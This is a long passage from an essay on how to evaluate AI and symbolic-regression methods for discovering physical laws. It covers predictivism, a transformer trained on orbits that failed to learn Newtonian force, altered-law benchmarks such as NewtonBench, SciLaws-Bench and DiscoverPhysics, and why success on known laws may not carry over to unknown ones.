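Developers who know the target law can adjust their method until it finds that law. Philosophers have long argued about a similar situation, in which a scientist builds a theory to fit known facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), early writers on the subject held that a theory predicted a fact if nobody had verified the fact when the theory was constructed, and accommodated it otherwise. Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly if the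 theory predicted it.

Barnes illustrates the appeal of predictivism in *The Paradox of Predictivism* with a self-described psychic who has never met you but makes many precise predictions about your future, all of which come true. You would start to take the psychic seriously, because guesswork would almost certainly have led to mistakes. The same list wouldn't impress anyone if the psychic had written it after the events.

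The philosopher John Worrall and others proposed that an old fact can support a theory as well as a new one, provided the scientist did not use it to build the theory. If timing mattered instead, no rediscovery could count as a successful prediction, because the law is always older than the method. By their criterion, recovering Newton's law is good evidence if the developers made every choice without consulting it, but poor evidence if they used it to choose the operations, the units or when to stop training.

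It is hard to tell from history whether scientists themselves give predictions extra credit. When Augustin Fresnel entered his wave theory of light for a French Academy prize, one of the judges, Siméon Poisson, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. An experiment then revealed the spot. Ronald Giere and Worrall disagree about whether the judges gave this success special weight. *State of the field*, a survey of work on novel prediction, cites their dispute as one of several cases that historians and philosophers have had to reevaluate.

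Hitchcock and Sober suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a bad practice only when scientists fail to guard against overfitting, or fitting the accidents of a particular data set along with the real pattern. Guarding against overfitting seems more useful here than banning the use of known facts. Symbolic regression's penalty for long formulas helps keep the formula from overfitting, but it doesn't stop developers from overfitting their settings to a handful of famous laws. To prevent that, they would need to set some laws aside, finish the design, and then run the method once on each of those laws.

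### A model that predicted orbits and failed

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave a neural network a known-answer test on gravity without building in Newton's laws. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers and was given no information about masses or forces.

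The model's orbit predictions scored above 0.9999, on a scale where 1 is perfect, for solar systems outside its training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

To test whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They reasoned that a network that already represented the orbits in Newton's terms should need only a few examples, since the force follows directly from the masses and the distance. For our solar system, they gave the network the true force at 1 percent of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly.

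They then fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force across thousands of simulated systems and ran symbolic regression on its answers. They did this five times, on five random samples, and got five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

where m₁ is one of the two masses. Three of the five formulas, including this one, didn't contain the distance at all. In a further experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which should have been simpler, and the resulting formula was again wrong.

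A failure like this could come from the test itself, if there were too few examples or the search could not express the right formula. Vafa and colleagues checked this by giving a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities. To estimate a force, the program looked up the two most similar cases among its examples. Symbolic regression on its answers recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so neither the examples nor the search caused the failure.

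Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on separate rules of thumb and behaved as if each sample had its own law of gravity. The disagreement between the five formulas probably matters more than the formulas themselves. Symbolic regression always returns a best-scoring formula, so we would expect unrelated ones if the network's errors had no simple pattern.

The team also ran a small test on three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest with no hint that these numbers were forces. Most results were poor, although all three models could surely have stated Newton's law on request, so a test that asked only for the law would have missed this weakness.

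Zhang (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the team, still thought in 2026 that AI models could not infer a universal law from sparse data. By then, two other groups had looked into why the network failed and reached different conclusions.

### Was the network at fault, or the test?

Liu and colleagues blame the network's design. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, with nothing to indicate which bins were neighbors. The network therefore had to learn the layout of space, and Liu and colleagues found that it had done so only roughly. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out the distance between two bodies or the force between them.

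They then trained networks on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding some noise to make the predictions more stable. What the networks represented depended on how many past positions they could use. When a network could use the last 100, its internal signals matched the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly and the force only approximately. The signals matched the force almost perfectly when the network could use just two. Liu and colleagues compare the first network to Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, and the second to Newton.

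This is a success, but they tried two positions because they knew Newton's laws need only two. The network with the longer history also made more accurate predictions. Someone who didn't know the law and chose between the two networks by accuracy would have picked the one without the precise representation of force.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the test. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and estimated the force from a weighted sum of its internal signals. This estimate had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the network's answers after fine-tuning in the manner of Vafa and colleagues. They think the network had contained the physics and that fine-tuning damaged it, partly because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass.

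They also found a case where fine-tuning made a network look better than it was. A network trained on simulated supernovas predicted them badly, and the weighted sum of its signals barely correlated with the gas's internal energy. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, but the network had apparently learned to compute the energy during fine-tuning rather than in its original training.

These findings weaken the claim that the orbit network contained nothing like Newton's law, but they don't show that the network used the law. Vafa and colleagues had pointed out that many different quantities may be readable from a network's signals, whether or not the network relies on them. A correlation of 0.91 leaves about a sixth of the variation in the force unexplained, which fits the rough map of space that Liu and colleagues found. Both follow-up studies also depended on knowing to look for force,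 and a person studying an unknown system wouldn't have that knowledge.

### Why failures carry more weight

With the numbers used earlier, a failure changes the odds of reliability more than a pass does. The table again assumes a prior probability of 0.2 and a 95 percent pass rate for reliable methods.

| Unreliable methods that pass | Probability of reliability after a pass | Effect of a pass on the odds | Probability of reliability after a failure | Effect of a failure on the odds |
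|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | × 9.5 | 0.01 | ÷ 18 |
| 50% | 0.32 | × 1.9 | 0.02 | ÷ 10 |
| 80% | 0.23 | × 1.2 | 0.06 | ÷ 4 |

A failure counts for most, relative to a pass, on easy tests, because many kinds of method can pass them but a reliable one should hardly ever fail. In general, a failure moves the odds that a method is reliable more than a pass does whenever the pass rate of unreliable methods is closer to 50 percent than that of reliable ones. If reliable methods pass 95 percent of the time, this holds whenever unreliable methods pass between 5 and 95 percent of the time.

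The rule reverses for very hard tests. If reliable methods pass only 30 percent of the time and unreliable ones 1 percent, a pass multiplies the odds that a method is reliable by 30, while a failure divides them by only about 1.4. So before drawing conclusions from a failure, we need some reason to think a reliable method would have passed. Vafa and colleagues' simple program provides part of that reason. But the program had the true masses and velocities, which the network had to infer from the orbits, and the program wasn't fine-tuned. If Internò and colleagues are right that fine-tuning can destroy what a good network has learned, good networks may fail this test often, and the failure is weaker evidence against the network.

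It is still strong evidence against the whole procedure of training such a network on orbits, fine-tuning it on forces and running symbolic regression on its outputs. Anyone who had used that procedure on a system with an unknown law would have got a formula like the double cosine, from a network whose predictions were almost perfect.

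## Tests with laws invented for the purpose

An altered-law test prevents a language model from passing by reciting a famous law. The testers invent a law or change a familiar one, program it into a simulator and let the model experiment on it. They can still check the model's answer because they chose the law, but the model can't have memorized that law, which makes the test more severe.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* gives a simple example in which gravity weakens with r^1.5 instead of r². Doubling the distance then cuts the force to about 35 percent, compared with 25 percent under Newton's law. A model that reproduces Newton's law gets this wrong, but two exact measurements are enough to show the difference.

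### Editing textbook laws

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, altered 12 well-known laws from different areas of physics to make 108 new ones. They treated each formula as a tree of operations and changed an operator or a number in it, for example turning an addition into a multiplication or a square into a cube. Easy laws differ from the original by one or two changes. Medium laws add one or two more changes to an easy law, and hard laws add one or two more to a medium one. Changing an exponent leaves the two sides of a formula with different units, so the team gave its physical constant new units to make them match.

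The model works as an agent that decides for itself what to do next. It chooses values for the inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and the simulator returns the result. In the simplest setting, the result comes straight from the altered law. In the other two, the altered law is one step in a chain of equations. The agent gets the other equations but has to infer the altered law from the final output. A second language model then judges whether the submitted formula is mathematically equivalent to the hidden one, ignoring the values of constants. Its judgments matched those of human experts 98.3 percent of the time.

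Zheng and colleagues tested eleven models, of which GPT-5 did best. It found the following percentages of the hidden laws:

| Setting | Easy laws | Medium laws | Hard laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered law alone | 90 | 90 | 88 |
| Simple system | 92 | 82 | 65 |
| Complex system | 73 | 63 | 40 |

GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, found only 17 percent of the easy laws even when it could query them directly. The eight reasoning models scored between 74 and 97 percent on the same tasks. GPT-4.1 could surely have recited most of the original laws, so an ordinary rediscovery test would have greatly overstated its ability.

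These scores come from measurements without noise. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) also leaves out noise when it tests newer models on NewtonBench. When Zheng and colleagues added a very small amount of noise (0.0001) to the measurements they gave GPT-5-mini, its accuracy fell by 12 to 16 percent. As they increased the noise, it found fewer of the right formulas, but the formulas it submitted predicted about as well as before.

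Zheng and colleagues also found that letting models run Python code helped the weaker ones but lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51 to 41 percent and GPT-5 from 76 to 73 percent. They suspect that the stronger models used the code to refine a formula that fitted fairly well and stopped looking for a better one, but they call their evidence only suggestive. Whatever the reason, a model's score without the tool may not hold when it has the tool.

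### Real problems and their parallel versions

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (September 2026) introduces SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark based on current research instead of textbooks. It has 118 problems in six disciplines, with data and published formulas from 381 papers. Each problem comes in two versions. In the real version, a model gets existing data and tries to find a formula that predicts new data better than the best published one. In the parallel version, it gets a simulator that runs on an altered formula and has to recover that formula.

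Several AI agents propose ways to alter a published formula. For example, they might take a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake and add a term for the energy that rock absorbs as the waves travel through it. The developers screen out proposals that fit the real data badly or break known scientific constraints, and a judge picks a simple and plausible one from the rest. The developers then fit the chosen formula's constants to the real data.

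The simulator's noise also comes from the real data. The developers take the differences between the measurements and the formula's predictions and remove any trend. They then add random draws from these adjusted differences to the simulator's output. Where this noise would obscure the law, they shrink the noise until the law accounts for about 90 percent of the variation.

A model starts the parallel version with no data. It can query the simulator ten times, choosing many input values each time, so it can collect about as many data points as the real version provides. It can also measure each point up to three times per query to average out noise. It has 30 turns to experiment, analyze the results and submit a formula.

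A language model gives each submission 0.25 for the right variables or general trend, 0.5 for the published formula, 0.75 for that formula with most of the added terms, and 1 for the complete altered law. In a sample of 135 submissions, its score matched the consensus of five experts exactly on only two thirds but was within one level on 98.5 percent, so averages are more trustworthy than single scores.

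To measure recall directly, the developers also gave each of fourteen models the names, units and typical ranges of a problem's variables, but no data, and asked for the standard formula. A model counted as recalling the formula if at least three of its five attempts matched. All fourteen recalled 11 of the formulas, none recalled 46, and some but not all recalled the other 61. The developers ran the same test with ten models on the textbook equations from AI Feynman. On average, those models recalled 59 percent of the textbook equations, compared with 28 percent of the SciLaws-Bench formulas. GPT-6 recalled 76 percent of the textbook equations. A language model that "rediscovers" the AI Feynman equations may therefore not need the data for most of them.

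Recall helped the models recover the published part of each altered law. They recovered at least that part in 92 percent of runs on formulas that every model recalled, and in 61 percent of runs on formulas that no model recalled. But they recovered the complete altered law only 12 to 13 percent of the time in both groups.

These figures also suggest that, of the runs that found the published part, about 14 percent went on to find the complete law on the formulas that every model recalled, compared with about 20 percent on those that no model recalled. Models may have stopped early because the formulas were familiar. However, every model recalled only 11 of the formulas, so the difference could easily have another cause.

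Results varied far more between models than between groups of formulas. GPT-6 recovered the complete law on 42 percent of all problems, and on 39 percent of those whose published formula no model recalled. GPT-4o-mini never recovered a complete law but still averaged 33 points out of 100 from partial credit. The rate of complete recovery therefore shows better than the average score whether a model can find something new.

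Models are improving quickly on the parallel problems. GPT-6 averaged 14 points more than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 9 more than Claude Opus 4.8. On the real problems, GPT-6 gained only about one point over GPT-5.5 in both predictive fit and scientific validity. These gains could be due to chance.

### Fourteen models and the Beer–Lambert law

The Beer–Lambert law is one of the 11 formulas that every model recalled. It relates the light that a solution absorbs to what is in the solution:

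A = ε · c · ℓ

Here A is the absorbance, c is the concentration of the absorbing substance, ℓ is the distance light travels through the solution, and ε is a constant that depends on the substance. In the parallel version, all fourteen models recovered this published form, so they would have passed an ordinary rediscovery test, but none recovered the complete altered law.

The developers don't print the altered law for this problem, but an invented one shows how such a failure can happen. Suppose the light always travels the same distance and absorbance levels off slightly in stronger solutions, so that

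A = c / (1 + 0.2c)

for concentrations between 0 and 1. The best straight line through zero has a slope of about 0.87 and is never more than about 0.04 away from this curve. Under the benchmark's rules, a single reading could have a typical error of up to 0.08, twice as large as the biggest gap. A model that expects a straight line would see what looks like one. If it averaged 30 readings at the highest concentration, the typical error would fall to about 0.015 and the gap would probably show. But it would have to doubt the familiar law before it had a reason to spend its queries there.

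### Good fits, invalid laws and poor choices

The real version of SciLaws-Bench shows how far a good fit can be trusted when nobody knows the right answer. It scores a formula's fit on new data, with 0.5 for matching the best published formula and 1 for perfect prediction. It scores scientific validity separately, as the share of requirements from the literature that the formula meets, such as staying non-negative or increasing with a certain input.

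Fit was a poor guide to validity. When the developers compared pairs of submissions to the same problem, the better-fitting one was also more valid in 54 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. A figure of 50 percent would mean no relationship. Even among pairs with a large difference in fit, the figure was only 66 percent. On a problem about how gold nuclei capture neutrons, the best-fitting formula, from Qwen3.7-Max, had a second peak that wasn't in the data and met only two of the five requirements.

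A valid formula can also predict badly. In one problem, the formula is for a quantity that describes how charge is distributed inside the proton, and the test uses higher momentum transfers than those in the data. GPT-5.4-mini tried six kinds of formula, and all of them fitted the data about equally well, so the data gave it almost no basis for choosing between them. Their predictions at the far end of the test range ran from 0.09 to 1.02. Seven of the fourteen models submitted formulas for this problem that met every validity requirement but scored zero for fit.

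A good fit on the real data doesn't mean that a model will recover the structure of the parallel law. For carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, GPT-5.5 beat the published formula on the real data with a cubic trend and seasonal waves. The altered law in the parallel version was an exponential. GPT-5.5 tried an exponential but then submitted a quadratic, and scored 0.25. On a problem about how crystals bend light, GPT-5.5 did poorly on the real data but recovered the parallel law completely. These comparisons are fairly loose, because the two versions use different data and scoring criteria.

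Models often find better formulas than they submit, as happened with the discarded exponential. The developers recovered the formulas that each model had tried and scored them on the test data. GPT-5.4-mini's best attempt beat its submission by 0.14 on average, while for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04. Some gap is inevitable, because the developers picked the best attempt after seeing the test scores.

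Having more attempts to choose from didn't help much either. GPT-5.4-mini solved each real problem 20 times and chose among its own answers. Going from 5 answers to 20 raised the best available fit by 4.5 points and the best available validity by 5.3, but the answers it chose improved by less than 2 points on either measure. When it picked one answer out of five, 60 percent of the time it passed over another that was at least as good on both measures and better on one. Choosing among answers is part of the method for a user who doesn't know the law.

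### Worlds with hidden parts

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that the agent in NewtonBench already knows which variables matter, something scientists often have to find out for themselves. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes this part of the test. It has 22 simulated worlds in which an agent releases particles and gets noisy readings of where they go. Some worlds contain invisible masses or an extra dimension, and in one the force periodically reverses direction. The agent is told that the laws may differ from ours but not how.

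At the end, the agent submits a short written explanation and a program that predicts motion. To pass, the agent must keep the average squared error of its predictions below 10 percent of the variation in the particles' paths. Its explanation must also score at least 9 out of 10 when a language model grades it using a rubric written by people.

Wiemann and colleagues tested eleven models. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 percent of the time on a single attempt, and it passed half of the worlds at least once in five attempts. The single-attempt figure is the relevant one for an unknown law, since a user could not be certain which of five attempts was right. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed only 22 percent of the time on a single attempt. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the law's constants. Both models consistently failed in worlds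 with important hidden structure.

Two runs in a world where the force reverses direction, differing only in the random seed, show that the choice of experiments can determine whether a model finds the law. In the first, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the particles' velocities were oscillating, measured them over longer times and found the law in four rounds. In the second, it guessed from the early readings that the force weakened in proportion to distance. It then measured over shorter and shorter times, during which the force hardly changed, so the guess fit every later experiment and the model confidently submitted the wrong law.

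In another world, the force fades more slowly with distance than an inverse-square force. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law anyway, and its predictions for new particles were almost perfect, but its explanation scored 5 out of 10. The predictions alone would have made it look as if Qwen3.5 had successfully rediscovered the inverse-square law.

### Exploring without a question

Even in DiscoverPhysics, the agent knows that there is a law to look for. In October 2026, Yang, Wang and colleagues removed that hint too (*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*). They put twelve models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told them to explore freely and report what they learned. The models could push, throw and carry objects and build their own instruments. In 14 of the 15 scenes, the team had changed one physical law, for instance by making heavier objects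 fall more slowly.

A run counted as a discovery if its report identified the changed law, including when it applied, and backed every claim with experiments. GPT-6-Astra made discoveries in 7 of its 42 runs in the changed scenes (16.7 percent), and the other eleven models made none. A model that made no discoveries could still have learned something about the law. Claude Opus 5 identified the changed law as often as GPT-6-Astra made discoveries, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence.

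Some models saw the anomaly and ignored it. In one scene, a hidden force drives a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object pauses the force for a while. GPT-6-Astra saw the ball start moving again by itself, postponed its planned collision, and worked out what had happened. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and continued with its plan.

When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra to look for changed laws and gave it a clue about each scene, its discoveries rose from 7 runs out of 42 to 12 (28.6 percent). With so few runs, part of the rise could be luck. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 didn't help, because the model usually stopped after about 40. Taking away its ability to build instruments lowered the discovery rate to 4.8 percent.

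The remaining scene had ordinary physics, so it was a negative control, a case with no changed law to find. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it because they claimed a changed law or explained ordinary events without enough support. It rejected none of GPT-6-Astra's three reports. One rejected report, from DeepSeek-Flash, said that a gray floor tile had low friction because a ball traveled farther on it, but the ball had already been moving when DeepSeek-Flash pushed it. NewtonBench and the parallel version of SciLaws-Bench always have a law to find, so they can't measure how often a model reports one that isn't there.

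### Objections and replies

Most invented laws are small edits of known ones. Wiemann and colleagues complain that NewtonBench only changes the parameters of familiar laws and keeps their form. This is a little unfair, since Zheng and colleagues changed operators as well as parameters in NewtonBench, but even their hard laws differ from the textbook versions by at most six changes. In SciLaws-Bench, a model can still get half the marks by recalling the published formula.

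Zheng and colleagues defend editing known laws as the best available compromise. Randomly generated equations are easy to produce and impossible to memorize, but they don't correspond to anything in nature. Obscure real laws do, but there are too few of them for a large test. This seems a good reason for editing, though it doesn't show that undiscovered laws are similar to the edited ones.

They also argue that their results should carry over to chemistry and biology, because scientists in every field isolate variables and work out how they are related. But in their own results, average accuracy ranged from 18 to 54 percent across areas of physics, so a score in physics may be a poor guide to performance in biology.

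Wiemann and colleagues make more modest claims. They describe their worlds as "deliberately curated rather than genuinely novel", with few particles and no faulty instruments. They also warn that training a model to do better on DiscoverPhysics might not make it better at science in general. SciLaws-Bench likewise acknowledges that it tests only part of the work of discovery, because it specifies the variables and the scientific context. Yang and colleagues give less of this help than the others, but they too say that extending their approach to questions without known answers will need further research.

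Tests in an altered world can also penalize sound knowledge. A physicist who measures an exponent of 1.9, give or take 0.1, has good reason to suspect that it is exactly 2, because forces in our world often follow an inverse-square law. In a simulator where 1.8 is just as likely as 2, the same guess would often be wrong. A model could therefore score poorly because of assumptions that would help it in a real laboratory.

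A model can also be too reluctant to propose a familiar law. One of the worlds in DiscoverPhysics has an ordinary inverse-square attraction, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had more trouble explaining it than other models did. This may be because the instructions had warned them that the laws might be unfamiliar.

*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) controls how much prior knowledge a model can use, so that testers can measure how its performance depends on that knowledge. SciLaws-Bench instead rejects altered laws that break the scientific constraints of the original problem. A model with prior knowledge of those constraints can still use them to rule out bad formulas, even though it can't recall the right one.

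The scoring rule matters as well. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a system scored on its forecasts of new experiments rather than on whether it found the right equation. Researchers could use the same check on an unknown law, since it doesn't require knowing the equation. But the inverse-square formula that Qwen3.5 submitted would have done very well on this check, unless the new experiments covered distances at which the formula clearly differs from the true law.

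## Known laws as a sample of unknown laws

Most invented laws are edited versions of known laws, so tests with them still depend on unknown laws being like known ones. A general reason to doubt this likeness is that known laws are not a random sample, since they are the ones people managed to find.

### How people came to have these laws

Short laws are easier to find because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. Even a short one can take a lot of work. Johannes Kepler spent four years and about 40 failed attempts on the orbit of Mars before trying an ellipse, as Udrescu and Tegmark recount in *AI Feynman* (2019). A law is also easier to find if it involves few variables, if its effect is large compared with measurement error, and if an experimenter can isolate it from other effects. People also mostly look for formulas they can write in notation they already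 use.

Textbook formulas are short. *Statistical Patterns in the Equations of Physics* (Constantin, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) counts the symbols in four collections of physics formulas. Its totals work out to about 12 symbols per formula for 100 equations from a famous lecture course, about 11 for 852 formulas from a physics handbook, and about 19 for 71 formulas that cosmologists have proposed for a field that may have driven the expansion of the early universe. The comparison is loose because the cosmologists' proposals all concern one quantity, but it fits the idea that established laws are shorter than the full range of candidates.

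An invented example shows how much this kind of selection can matter. Suppose nature has 500 short laws and 500 long ones, and people have found 80 percent of the short laws and 20 percent of the long ones. Suppose also that a method recovers 95 percent of short laws and 10 percent of long ones.

| | Short laws | Long laws | Method's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | 400 | 100 | 78% |
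| Still unknown | 100 | 400 | 27% |

A test on every known law, with nothing left out and no cheating, would give 78 percent. The method would then succeed about a third as often on the laws that people actually want. (Medical researchers call this kind of error spectrum bias.)

Some laws, though, are unknown only because nobody has measured the right quantities yet. A new instrument or material may make it possible to find several short, easy laws.

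### A hundred out of a hundred

Suppose a method passes 100 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 3 percent or more, the chance of passing all 100 would be at most 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.048. So we can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. This limit applies only to cases drawn from the same population as the tests, so 100 passes on short laws don't limit the failure rate for long ones.

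In 2019, Udrescu and Tegmark tested their program, AI Feynman, on 100 equations from the textbook *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*. For each equation, they drew random values for the variables, usually between 1 and 5, and calculated the result, to make a table of 100,000 rows. AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations from the tables, while Eureqa, the best program they could find to compare it with, recovered 71.

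The 3 percent bound doesn't apply here, even to textbook equations. Udrescu and Tegmark adjusted their program to do well on these 100 equations, and they say the equations should count as a training set. The tests were not independent either. Friction (F = μN), the force on a charge (F = qE), the energy of a photon (E = ħω) and a rule for angular momentum (L = nħ) come from different parts of physics, but the program treats all four as the same equation, y = x₁x₂. This is partly because the benchmark lets constants of nature such as ħ vary like any other input, which *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023) lists as one of the benchmark's limitations. The program solved about a quarter of the 100 equations just by making the units match.

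Udrescu and Tegmark also ran a better test. With the program's settings already fixed, they picked 20 harder equations from other textbooks, and the program solved 18. With 2 failures in 20, the failure rate on such equations could be as high as 28 percent at the same level of confidence. Bad luck probably doesn't explain the difference between the two sets, because two failures falling at random among all 120 equations would both land in the harder 20 only about 3 percent of the time.

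On a further set of formulas, mostly arbitrary combinations of functions, the program's success rate fell to 67 percent. Udrescu and Tegmark attribute the drop to the program's reliance on simplifying properties, which physics formulas often have and arbitrary ones usually don't. For example, a result may depend on two positions only through the distance between them, or a formula may split into two factors with no variables in common. Each property the program finds makes the remaining problem smaller. Nemenman points out that we shouldn't necessarily expect such properties in data from living things, even where the underlying structure is fairly simple.

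Notation also affected which formulas the program could find, though it doesn't change the physics they describe. One of the two failures was a formula from electrostatics that would have taken the program about 100 times the age of the universe to reach. Udrescu and Tegmark note that different units would have removed a factor of 4π, which took seven symbols to write, and that with a symbol for squaring the program could have found the rest of the formula quickly.

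### Balls dropped from a bridge

Textbook equations also come with clean data, because testers calculate it from the equation. In *Discovery of Physics from Data*, de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019) instead used measurements of real objects for one of the most familiar laws in physics, that gravity gives every falling object the same acceleration, about 9.8 meters per second squared.

In 2013 a group dropped balls from a bridge in Vancouver, twice each, and filmed the falls of about 35 meters with a handheld iPad. De Silva and colleagues used the data from ten of the balls, including a golf ball, a baseball, basketballs and plastic whiffle balls with holes in them. They estimated each ball's height in every frame and calculated its acceleration from the changes in height. Then they applied SINDy, a method that fits a list of candidate terms to the data and repeatedly removes those with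 small coefficients. The list contained products and powers of height and velocity.

When SINDy treated each ball separately, most of the equations contained a term for height, which has practically no effect on a ball's acceleration over 35 meters. Two equations left out air resistance. De Silva and colleagues then required all the balls to share the same terms. The height terms disappeared, leaving a constant and a velocity term, which is a sensible form. But the constants, which should have been close to 9.8 for every ball, ranged from 6.7 to 9.8, so from these data alone one might conclude that gravity differs from ball to ball. For several balls, including both basketballs, the velocity term had the wrong sign, as if the air were pushing them down.

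The same method had recovered the law almost perfectly from simulated drops without noise. Someone who had seen only this known-answer test would have had little reason to expect the problems the method had outside the simulations.

De Silva and colleagues think that Galileo rolled balls down ramps because he understood that air resistance would interfere. Balls move slowly on a ramp, so the air hardly affects them. To design that experiment, he already had to suspect which influence to remove. Someone has usually done this work before a law reaches a textbook, but a person studying a new system may not know what to remove. The requirement that all the balls share the same terms was also very useful prior knowledge.

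Using the data that the discoverers had can make known-answer tests more realistic. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) introduces a benchmark of historical equations and uses such data for some of them. This addresses the problem of unrealistically clean data, but the equations are still ones that somebody managed to find.

### A discovery with almost nothing to fit

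Better data would have helped with the falling balls, but Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that some discoveries don't start from data that need explaining. His example is general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

Newton's theory made extremely accurate predictions at the time, and experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's weight is proportional to its resistance to being moved. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. A program that improves its formula by reducing the error would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy suspects it would have added the extra planet instead of rebuilding the theory of space and time.

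Einstein wanted to resolve a conflict between theories. Newton's gravity acts directly across a distance, while electricity and magnetism work through fields. He also realized that a person falling from a roof would not feel any gravity. He needed the mathematics of curved spaces to turn this into equations, so he went to his friend Marcel Grossmann for help. In 1913 they came very close to the right equations, but rejected them by mistake and lost two years. Einstein then checked the finished theory against Mercury's orbit, and the measurements of starlight bending around the Sun came years later.

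Machine rediscoveries have mostly used plentiful data, so on this argument they provide little evidence about whether a method could make discoveries like Einstein's. In the solar-system study by Lemos and colleagues, the planetary positions came from relativistic equations and so contained slight traces of Einstein's theory. The program still returned Newton's law, and the team counted this as a success. That was fair for a test of rediscovery, but in 1900 the same result would have been a reason to stop looking for a more accurate law.

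Zahavy goes further and argues that large language models can't make such leaps at all. The point about evidence doesn't depend on this stronger claim, which researchers can test more directly with models trained only on text from before a discovery. General relativity is a single case, and perhaps an extreme one. Kepler found the ellipse by fitting tables of observations, and a chemist with a thousand new measurements is closer to Kepler's position than to Einstein's.

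### Alternatives that nobody has conceived

The philosopher Kyle Stanford raises a broader worry in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they can think of. This is good reasoning only if the truth is among the theories they have thought of, and Stanford argues that in the past it often wasn't. The evidence physicists had for Newton's mechanics in 1800 fitted relativity equally well, but nobody had conceived of relativity. Stanford's main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Charles Darwin's. Because this has happened repeatedly, he concludes that today's scientists are probably missing good alternatives too.

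Symbolic regression partly escapes this problem because it can compare millions of formulas that no person has considered. But people still choose the variables and operations, and in a known-answer test they can ensure that the right formula is available, as Lemos and colleagues did by supplying the distance between bodies. Udrescu and Tegmark left out equations with derivatives or integrals. Tests like these can't measure how often a necessary variable or operation will be missing when the law is unknown. Testers could get some idea of what happens then by removing a necessary operation and recording whether the method reports a failure or returns a wrong formula.

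Modern scientists probably explore far more alternatives than Darwin's contemporaries did, which weakens Stanford's induction somewhat. This helps less in defending a program that has a fixed list of a dozen operations.

### How much resemblance is enough

Despite these arguments, rediscoveries can still be evidence about unknown laws, because many open problems look a lot like solved ones. An engineer who wants to know how the resistance of a new alloy changes with temperature can expect a smooth curve, a few variables and a familiar kind of formula. A method's success on older alloys is therefore good evidence that it will work on the new one.

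Mathematical forms may also recur across laws, as the inverse-square form seems to. Constantin and colleagues ranked the symbols in each of four collections of formulas from most to least common. In three of the collections, each symbol was about 28 percent rarer than the one before it, although the formulas came from many areas of physics. If undiscovered laws follow the same pattern, the known laws are a better sample of them than they seem.

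However, Constantin and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as the need for units to match, the pressure to communicate efficiently and a preference for familiar mathematics. Their collection of 71 formulas proposed for the early universe suggests that habit is a large part of the cause. At most a few of these formulas can be right, yet their symbols follow nearly the same pattern, with each symbol about 22 percent rarer than the one ranked above it. So physicists seem to write formulas like this whether or not the formulas are correct. To see whether the pattern appears without human habits, Constantin and colleagues suggest having a program evolve formulas selected only for how well they fit physical data. They report that preliminary experiments support a role for nature.

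The most useful reply is that known and unknown cases only need to be alike in the features that success depends on. Evans and Thébault (2019), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, discuss an example from geology. Nobody can visit the Earth's core, so researchers squeezed iron between diamonds and heated it with lasers until its pressure and temperature matched those in the cores of planets. The sample differed from a planet's core in most other ways, including size, but that doesn't matter if how well iron conducts heat, which is what they measured, depends on pressure and temperature and not on size.

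Geologists know from physics which features to match. There is a partial equivalent for law extraction. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, asked how much noise makes a law impossible to identify by any method. As noise increases, the correct formula's advantage in fit shrinks, until a trivial formula such as "the answer is always 5" becomes the better bargain because it is so much simpler. For a reasonably large data set, this happens when the typical error of a measurement reaches about

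s = √( V · N / (2C + (k − 1) · ln N) )

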